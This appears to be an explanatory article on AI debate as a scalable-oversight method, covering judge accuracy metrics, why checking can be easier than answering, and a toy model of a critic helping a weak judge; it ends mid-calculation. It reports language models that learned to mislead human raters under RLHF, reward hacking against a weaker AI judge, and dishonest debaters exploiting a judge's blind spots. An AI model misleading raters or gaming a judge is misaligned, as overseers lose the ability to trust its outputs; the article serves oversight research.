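# Why AI debate can make a weak judge more accurate than chance, and why it depends on checking being easier than answering

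## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to beat a coin flip?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. The judge often could not answer the question alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot do or fully check themselves.

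Most experiments on debate report how often the judge picks the right answer. Flipping a coin gets half of all two-way questions right on average, so the judge's accuracy should be compared both with 50% and with what the judge would achieve without debate.

### The supervision problem

Developers train AI assistants partly on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers adjust the first model so its answers earn higher predicted scores. A common variant replaces the human raters with an AI model. Both methods train the model to give answers the raters approve of. As long as the raters can tell right from wrong, those answers are the correct ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters can't tell,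 this training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how wide that gap can get. They applied RLHF to two models of about seven billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote short programs, and paid people to judge the outputs before and after. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Much of the difficulty came from time pressure, since raters had three minutes for a passage of some 5,000 tokens, while the answer key came from readers with no time limit. The models are also old. Still, ordinary training for approval produced this effect without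 anyone asking the models to mislead.

The same thing can happen with an AI rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only source of reward. The accuracy of the trained model's answers peaked early and then fell while its reward kept rising, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

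Irving and his co-authors rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling pictures. They can't perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Tasks are harder still to supervise when an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, and so might the reply to that objection. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point the person can judge.

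### How the game works

Two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

The 2018 paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. A judge who stopped here would probably choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't considered, and Alaska now looks better. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should end when neither debater expects to change the judge's mind by saying more, which may be well after the judge first feels sure.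 The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons it for a new proposal, such as Hawaii, has in effect conceded.

Training turns the judge's verdict into a reward for each debater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have the judge vote eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In general, Alice receives *r*, her share of the votes, and Bob receives 1 − *r*. Because the total is fixed, each debater has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues rejected the alternative of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because the trainers have no independent test of honesty and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie.

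That reason is weak if one debater is much stronger than the other, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. To avoid this, the same model usually plays both parts. In the original design, both debaters choose their answers freely and may choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, which guarantees a disagreement and lets the experimenters score the result. The debater assigned the correct answer is then called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either model "believes".

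Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This assumes that the judge can check a well-chosen point more easily than answer the original question. They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment on images of digits, and they treated whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

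### Helping a judge, producing a reward, taking a vote

The 2018 proposal uses debate as a training method. After training, the model gives its answer without needing a debate. OpenAI's public summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals".

Many of the experiments since then have used a simpler test that involves no training. Researchers prompt existing models to argue, show the transcript to a judge and count the correct verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this is a stand-in. The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters that have finished training against the judge's verdicts, not to models that have only been told to be persuasive. Such models may, for example, be poor liars because they were previously trained to be honest.

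*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) falls somewhere in between. One model proposes an answer, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The paper assesses how well those labels would work as rewards, without training on them. Someone who wants a single answer may not care in which direction the judge errs, but the direction matters in training. A judge who approves a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work, whereas a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward.

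Other research uses "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. The aim is to improve the group's answers, and there is no judge or assigned opponent. Much of the benefit seems to come from the vote. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), one model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 72% for a single copy to 77% for a majority vote without discussion.

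Theoretical accounts differ on whether discussion between models should improve accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two. One gives conditions under which discussion beats a plain vote. In the other, discussion among similar agents changes their opinions without making them more accurate on average. Experiments on judging fit the second account better. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that had to decide whether an answer was correct, and no discussion did better than its strongest participant working alone. These findings are about models conferring, and they don't settle whether an opponent with something to gain can help a weaker judge.

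### Why 50% can be the wrong floor

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each is correct half the time. Flipping a coin will give the right answer to 50% of such questions, and so will any fixed habit, such as always choosing the first answer. The judge's edge over chance is its accuracy minus 50%, so a judge with 84% accuracy has an edge of 34 percentage points.

The baseline rises above 50% when one verdict is correct more often than the other, which is normal when a judge approves or rejects a capable model's work. The strongest model that Elasky and colleagues used on programming problems solves about 74% of them. A judge who approved all of its programs without reading them would therefore be right about 74% of the time and would appear to beat a coin flip by 24 points.

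In an invented set of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One judge approves all 100. Another approves 64 of the right answers and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 80% accurate, but only the second judge's verdicts help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues chose, separates the two by scoring each kind of verdict on its own. The score for approvals is twice the number of correct approvals, divided by the sum of the approvals the judge gave and the approvals the judge should have given. The score for rejections works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, weighted equally. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so 0.44 overall. The discerning judge gets 0.86 and 0.62, or 0.74 overall. The averaging matters because plain F1, which scores only one kind of verdict,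 changes depending on which kind is labeled positive, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. Write TP for right answers the judge approved, TN for wrong answers the judge rejected, FP for wrong answers approved and FN for right answers rejected. Then

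MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The discerning judge scores 0.51. The judge who approves everything gets zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Random verdicts also average about 0, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. Macro-F1 has no such fixed score for guessing. On these 100 answers, a coin would get roughly 0.45, slightly more than the judge who approves everything. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because a classifier can score high on it only by doing well in all four categories. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as a sign that the model has begun to exploit the judge.

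### Better than what?

Even on balanced questions, "debate works" can mean that a judge who hears a debate is more accurate than chance, than the same judge working alone, or than a judge who hears only one side.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a one-sided setup that Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater cannot trust the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, which used human debaters and human judges, the judges were 84% accurate after debates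 and 74% accurate after consultancies.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with open consultancy, a fairer version in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is correct.

The table gives invented results for 100 two-way questions, with each answer correct on 50 of them.

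| Condition | Correct verdicts | Edge over chance | Compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| Consultancy | 65 | +15 | −15 |
| Debate | 72 | +22 | −8 |
| Judge alone | 80 | +30 | 0 |

In the consultancy row, the judge gets 45 of 50 questions right when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 20 of 50 when it argues for the wrong one, or 65% overall. With debate, the judge gets 72% right, which beats consultancy by 7 points and a coin flip by 22. But suppose the debates corrected 8 of the judge's 20 original mistakes and talked the judge out of 16 answers that had been right. The judge would then have 8 fewer correct answers than before the debates, and a supervisor would have done better to rely on the judge alone.

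Something close to this happened in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where judges gave their views before and after reading a debate on a little-known scientific or technological development. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which is still 29 points above chance. The drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068), so it may be partly noise. In the same set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

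Their human judges show the opposite combination, a small edge over chance and a large gain. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. This 16-point gain would have been easy to miss without a record of the judges' prior beliefs, because 57.6% is only slightly better than a coin flip. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

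How far an unaided judge's accuracy is from chance depends mostly on what the judge can see. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had not read the story being debated, and in 91% of the debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. For them, working alone was close to flipping a coin. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes Anthropic experiments in which AI judges were also close to chance without a debate, scoring 54%, but scored 76% with one.

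A judge that has all the material the debaters have can score well above 50% on its own, so debate has to improve on that score rather than on chance. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task they tried. But on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, judges were little or no more accurate with debate than without it, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than on its own.

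## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

A judge who cannot answer a question may still be able to check something about it, and debate depends on that difference. Suppose the judge has one hour, and working out the answer from scratch would take a thousand. Debate can help if the dispute turns on a claim that settles the question and that the judge can test within the hour. Write *B* for the judge's budget, *G* for the cost of generating the answer and *C* for the cost of the check. The assumption is then

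C ≤ B < G

People often shorten this to "verification is easier than generation", which is a weaker condition. If finding an answer took a thousand hours and checking it took a hundred, verification would be ten times easier than generation but still too slow for this judge. One of the debaters must also be able to find the right claim, and the opponent must not have an equally convincing claim for the wrong answer.

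### Multiplying and factoring

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons used the number 8,616,460,799 to illustrate the difference between finding an answer and checking it. It is the product of two primes, numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves. The obvious way to find them is to divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since the smaller factor is 89,681, this takes nearly 8,700 divisions. Anyone who has both factors, 89,681 and 96,079, can check them in a few minutes by multiplying them on paper.

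A computer now factors Jevons's number instantly, but factoring longer numbers is still much harder than checking the factors. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that cryptographers set as a public challenge. Weis found its two prime factors, each 135 digits long, in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Multiplying the factors by the school method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in far less than a second. Checking only the last three digits is even quicker and would rule out most wrong pairs. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

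Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that the September result came from computing capacity, not a new algorithm. But Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not specify which. A much faster way to factor would shrink the gap between *G* and *C* by lowering *G*, while multiplication would take as much computation as before.

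### P, NP and witnesses

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no problems. The first, P, contains roughly the problems that a computer can solve efficiently. A problem is in P if some procedure answers every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers are efficient to check with the right help. That help is a witness, a short piece of evidence. For each problem in NP there is a fast checking procedure *V* such that, for any input *x*,

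the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short witness w for which V(x, w) accepts

When the true answer is "no", nothing anyone submits will make *V* accept.

A map shows twenty towns with roads between some pairs of them, and we want to know whether it has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town exactly once. We can check a proposed route, called a witness, by looking up whether its twenty roads exist. Without a route, a solver who listed every possible round trip would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ to go through. Faster methods exist, but all the known ones become impractically slow on the hardest large maps.

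Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem. Most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ, but this is unproven. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check solutions can also find one by testing candidates in turn, so the extra work in finding a solution is the search. If P and NP were equal, a clever method could always avoid most of that search. The paper also cautions that for work such as creative writing, the check is only an approximate judgement of quality. Using such a check to choose among candidates raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

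The definition of NP requires a witness, meaning a short proof that can be checked quickly, only when the answer is "yes". For example, showing a route is enough to prove that some round trip visits every city exactly once, but nobody knows a short, general way to prove that no such trip exists.

### Three tasks called verification

"Verification" can mean judging an answer with no help, checking an answer that comes with a proof, or checking a single alleged flaw. The costs are very different, as they are for a computer program:

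| Task | What the judge receives | Question about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a bare answer | The program | Does it do its job on every possible input? |
| Checking a proof | The program and a step-by-step argument that it works | Does each step follow from the ones before? |
| Checking a named flaw | The program and one input that allegedly breaks it | Does it fail on this input? |

No procedure can correctly judge every program that comes without a proof. Checking a formal proof is mechanical and takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. When a debater names a flaw in a program, the judge checks it by running the program once.

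Everyday examples of easy verification often leave out what is hard to check. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while almost anyone can quickly tell whether it works. But visitors can only tell whether the features they try work, and they would learn very little about whether a hacker could steal users' passwords.

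One example (a witness) is enough to show that a flaw exists, but a claim that there are no flaws covers every place where one could be. In a proof of 500 steps that take ten minutes each to check, confirming one faulty step takes ten minutes, while confirming that there are none takes about 83 hours. Checking every case is even harder for programs, because one that reads just 16 characters (128 binary digits) has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent (quoted by Luu in *Testing v. informal reasoning*).

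Some claims that something does not exist have short proofs. For example, a program with no loops or recursion cannot run forever, and a reader can see that quickly. But many such claims have no known short proof, and the judge of a long argument usually has to assess one of these.

To decide whether an answer is free of serious errors, a judge working alone would have to check for every possible flaw. Debate is meant to let the judge check just one. An opponent who gains by exposing an error searches for one and names it, and the judge checks only that. The opponent therefore has to locate the error, which is a separate skill from noticing that something is wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026), which evaluates mathematical proofs, scores the two skills separately. A system earns one kind of credit for recognising that a proof is invalid and another only if it identifies the first wrong step.

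If the opponent points to no flaw that the judge can confirm, the judge accepts the answer. The judge infers from the opponent's failure that the answer has no flaws, but this is not proof. The inference is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to find flaws and show them to the judge.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition behind the claim comes from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. NP therefore supports the claim only for problems where checking is easy.

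His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose such a procedure existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and looping for ever if the prediction is "halts". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

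A commenter on the post showed that the factoring example can be reversed in a similar way. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but much harder to recognise such a number from the product alone. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal languages, attributes the difference to the fact that someone generating an example can choose an easy one, while someone recognising examples must handle whatever they are given.

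Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, replied that the person checking can also reject an answer that is hard to check and ask for an easier one. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, the height would be very hard to measure, but they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. They should send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts.

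Other commenters also argued that whoever gives an answer should supply the evidence for it. In Wentworth's example, the programmer hands over a program without any argument that it halts. Verification in the sense of NP means checking an answer together with its proof, so the programmer should have to provide a proof that the program halts, and the judge can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Someone who makes a number by multiplying two primes can give those primes as the proof.

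Rejecting whatever is hard to check protects the judge from being fooled, but it also means rejecting correct answers that have no easy proof. This matters little in the sand example, because a taller pile is just as good. But a scientific question may have only one right answer, and even the shortest argument for it may be more than the judge can check. If a question has no witness at all, the judge would reject every answer.

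Christiano pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. In his view, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried the death penalty. He argued that a checking method has to work on every input, because an adversary will look for the inputs on which it fails, including ones that look ordinary to the judge.

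Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He argued that a meaningful probability of catching each fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. He accepted that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But it is quite easy to confirm a security hole once someone has correctly identified it. If AI systems do the searching, people need only confirm what they find. Christiano asked for a counterexample, a real weakness that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

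One commenter objected that a person who fixes each flaw an AI reports still doesn't know whether any remain. A supervisor wants to be able to trust a statement that everything is fine, and a list of confirmed flaws can't establish that.

Wentworth doubted that the absence of counterexamples meant much, because people would mostly fail to notice any flaws too subtle for them to confirm, and would also struggle to verify a supposed example. He proposed looking for counterexamples in a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs and in jury trials. The notorious unreliability of jury trials suggested to him that jurors can fail to see that an argument is bad even after a lawyer exposes it. Another commenter questioned the jury example, since juries might also go wrong because courts explain the rules badly or jurors ignore them.

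Christiano's last reply was that the question is one of degree, so researchers can test it by looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. Software also offers an independent test, because someone who can't explain a weakness can still prove it is real by breaking into the system. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

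Wentworth's example shows that judging a bare answer can be far harder than producing one. It doesn't address the narrower claim that debate relies on, which is Christiano's claim about flaws that someone has pointed out. The contest entries are some evidence for that claim, but people wrote them, and a system much better than people at hiding flaws might hide them in ways that are hard to explain. Software is also a favourable case for the claim, because a person who finds a flaw in a program can prove it by exploiting it, which is possible in few other subjects.

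The two still disagree about how far checking can be trusted outside such cases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of the difference between their views on AI comes from Christiano's belief that verification is generally easy, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Easy checks often miss properties that matter, as in Wentworth's counterexamples from household goods. A buyer can tell at once that a chair is comfortable, but may take months to connect it with a sore neck.

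### What language models can check

Researchers can measure how much easier it is for language models to check an answer than to find one, and the difference varies a good deal with the task. In 2021 a team at OpenAI trained a model to choose the best of many candidate solutions to school mathematics problems, and many later methods for improving models have also relied on checking being easier than answering. By 2023, however, other researchers had described a "generative AI paradox", in which models produced impressive work and then did poorly on questions about it.

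The round-trip problem gives the clearest example of a gap between checking and finding. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to score a valid trip above an invalid one on the same map. On new maps, it ranked the pair correctly 99.3% of the time. When the researchers had the same model generate trips, it produced no valid ones, even for the maps in its training data. The ranking test was fairly easy, since the model only had to compare two trips and a single missing road is enough to rule one out.

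Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it depends partly on how many correct answers the question has, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. If there is exactly one, anyone who can find it can check other people's answers by comparing them with it, so checking is at most about as hard as finding. But most questions people put to a language model have many acceptable answers. This method fails for those questions, because an answer can differ from the one the checker found and still be correct.

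Finding a correct answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. Someone who guesses at random from *S* possible responses, of which *A* are correct, needs *S*/*A* guesses on average. With a million possible responses, that is a million guesses if one is correct and four if 250,000 are. Checking an answer doesn't necessarily get easier too. Chandak and colleagues compare the set of correct answers to a dartboard, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge, which separates correct answers from incorrect ones, may be no easier to trace. Checking is sometimes easy even when there are many correct answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and you can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit.

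They also measured both abilities in Alibaba's Qwen models, on the MMLU-Pro exam questions and on hard competition mathematics. The models verified answers about as accurately as they generated them, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. Strict scoring may partly explain this. To pass a question, a model had to judge each option separately, accepting the correct one and rejecting every wrong one. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60% of the ten-option questions.

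Choosing among options shown together was much easier. One reason is that wrong options often look different from right ones. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options without the questions, it scored 83% on a two-option version of the TruthfulQA test. A judge's score in debates between a correct answer and an incorrect one could therefore overstate how well the judge would do with a single answer that might be wrong.

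Models grade answers much more accurately when they are given the correct answer. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 had an agreement score of 0.72 when given only the question and the response, and 0.98 when also given the reference answer. The score, Scott's π, corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect. A model roughly 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answer. On other exam questions, where people had graded the responses, more than 80% of the strongest unaided judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. These errors are more harmful than rejections of correct answers when verdicts are used as rewards.

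Recalling facts involves little search, so it follows a different pattern. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it when asked. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original facts faded faster than the ability to recognise them.

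Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in larger commercial models, using facts that appear more or less often in public text. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. This comparison overstates the gap, because chance is 50% on the yes-or-no questions and close to zero on the scores, but a 34-point edge is still useful. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model accepts only the true score 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts both or neither.

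The gap between recalling and recognising facts was widest for those with moderate coverage. Models could both recall and recognise recent share-index prices, which appear in many places, but often could do neither with old lottery numbers. Extra reasoning time didn't close the gap. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. The commercial models had similar trouble with weekly music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A debater could mislead such a judge by defending an answer that used to be true.

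Checking an answer is sometimes harder than finding one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that models were better at writing test oracles, pieces of code that define a program's correct output, than at telling which existing oracles were right. It also points out that most comparisons give the verifier a standard to apply. Writing that standard, for instance by listing every acceptable answer, is itself a generation task.

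*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that as models got better at generating solutions during training, they did not make matching gains in verifying them. Developers who want a better judge may have to train it to judge. These measurements mostly compare how well a model answers with how well the same model checks answers. In debate, one model finds the flaw and a weaker one has to confirm it, so the gap between critic and judge matters more.

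## How can one pointer to a checkable fact help a weak judge?

A judge who can check only one step of a long argument does barely better than a coin flip. The same judge can do much better if an opponent points to the right step to check, and a small invented model shows how much better.

Alice makes a claim and supports it with an argument of *n* steps. The claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, every step is sound, and if it is false, exactly one step is wrong. The judge has time to check one step. The judge reports an error with probability *s* if that step is wrong (the hit rate) and with probability *f* if it is sound (the false-alarm rate). The judge rejects the claim after reporting an error and accepts it otherwise.

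### The same judge with and without a critic

Suppose the judge picks a step at random. If the claim is true, the step is sound and the judge accepts with probability 1 − *f*. If the claim is false, the judge lands on the wrong step with probability 1/*n* and rejects with probability *s*. Otherwise the judge lands on a sound step and rejects with probability *f*, which is the right verdict for a bad reason. Together,

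P(reject, if the claim is false) = s/n + f(n − 1)/n = f + (s − f)/n

True and false claims are equally common, so

accuracy = ½(1 − f) + ½[f + (s − f)/n] = ½ + (s − f)/(2n)

Now add a critic, Bob, who wins only if the judge rejects the claim. Bob therefore always objects, naming the wrong step if there is one and some sound step if there isn't. The judge checks whichever step Bob names:

accuracy = ½(1 − f) + ½s = ½ + (s − f)/2

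The table gives the expected results for 1,000 claims, with *n* = 99, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3.

| Step the judge checks | True claims accepted, of 500 | False claims rejected, of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random one | 350 | about 153 | 50.3% |
| The one Bob names | 350 | 400 | 75% |

The judge is equally good at checking in both rows. Bob adds only the location of the error, which multiplies the judge's edge over chance by 99. The second formula doesn't include the length of the argument. With 999 steps, the edge from checking a random step would shrink to 0.025 percentage points, but the edge with Bob would stay at 25 percentage points, as long as Bob could still find the error and the steps were no harder to check.

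Even with time to check all 99 steps, a judge without a critic would do far worse than one who checked only the right step. If the judge rejected a claim at the first alarm, practically every true claim would be rejected, because the chance of 99 checks without a false alarm is 0.7⁹⁹. Counting the alarms would be better, but a true claim sets off 29.7 on average and a false one 30.2, and the count varies by four or five from one claim to the next. Even with the best cut-off and independent errors, the judge would be right only about 52% of the time.

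### False alarms

Bob objects to true and false claims alike, so the judge can learn only by checking his objections. A judge who believes every objection (*s* = *f* = 1) is right half the time, and so is one who dismisses every objection (*s* = *f* = 0). The judge does better than chance only if *s* is greater than *f*. If the hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3, either raising the hit rate to 0.9 or cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 brings accuracy to 80%.

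When the claim is true, Bob is the dishonest debater and will look for the sound step that seems most suspicious. The relevant *f* is therefore the false-alarm rate on steps an opponent picked because they look wrong, which may be much higher than the rate on ordinary steps. If *f* rose to 0.6, accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%.

False alarms reduce accuracy more when most claims are true. If 74% of claims were true, the judge with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 would be right 72.6% of the time, slightly less than the 74% it would get by accepting every claim.

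In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree with an answer, so an objection was some evidence that the answer was wrong, but it was not reliable enough to accept without checking. On programming problems, about 15% of the objections from their larger Qwen critic were to correct programs, as were about 33% of those from a smaller one. The critics also endorsed wrong answers, which made up between 7% and 20% of all the answers they reviewed on programming and visual puzzles.

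Some of the false objections were easy to check. One critic said a puzzle answer had a 7 in a certain cell, a value the puzzle never uses, but anyone could look at the cell and see that it contained a 6. But another critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and got the wrong output. A judge who cannot run the program has to repeat the whole trace to find the omission.

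Judges also missed real errors, even when the critic told them where to look. One faulty program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test results that included a special case for 0 that did not exist in the code, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

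*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows that *s* − *f* can vary sharply with question difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which chose what to challenge. An answer counts as stopped if Haiku rejected it or Sonnet changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the exchange stopped 85% of wrong answers and 33% of right ones, close to the invented figures above. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it stopped 68% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that Haiku could tell wrong answers from right ones.

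### What a small edge is worth

Because training rewards debaters for winning, the judge's edge affects what they learn. Alice wins with probability 1 − *f* when she defends a true claim and 1 − *s* when she defends a false one. Honesty therefore raises her chance of winning by

(1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f

With the numbers above, she wins 70% of debates when honest and 20% when lying. If *s* were only 0.52 and *f* were 0.50, she would win 50% when honest and 48% when lying. She would still have a weak incentive to be honest, and training repeats the game many times.

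This calculation assumes that the hit rate is the same for every lie. If the judge has a blind spot, a kind of false claim for which the hit rate is below *f*, then lying there earns more reward than honesty, and training rewards debaters for finding it. Irving and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, under which an experiment shows that honesty is the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar, even the most effective one.

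A supervisor can also combine several judges. Suppose five judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90

Results of this kind, known as jury theorems, go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. According to *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), the theorems' message that many people deciding together tend to do better than a few or one holds only in suitable circumstances.

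A majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge when each judge is right more than half the time on both true claims and false claims. The judge with a critic is right on 70% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and a majority of five such judges would be right on 84% and 94%. Judges who each check a random step don't meet this condition, because they accept about 70% of claims whether or not the claims are true. A large panel of them would accept nearly everything by majority and would be right half the time.

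Independence matters just as much. Suppose a misconception makes all five judges wrong on the same 20% of claims, and on the rest each judge is independently right 93.75% of the time. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 75%, but the majority is now right only 79.8% of the time, and adding judges could not raise that above 80%.

AI judges share a great many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between the errors of each pair of models, and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

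k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

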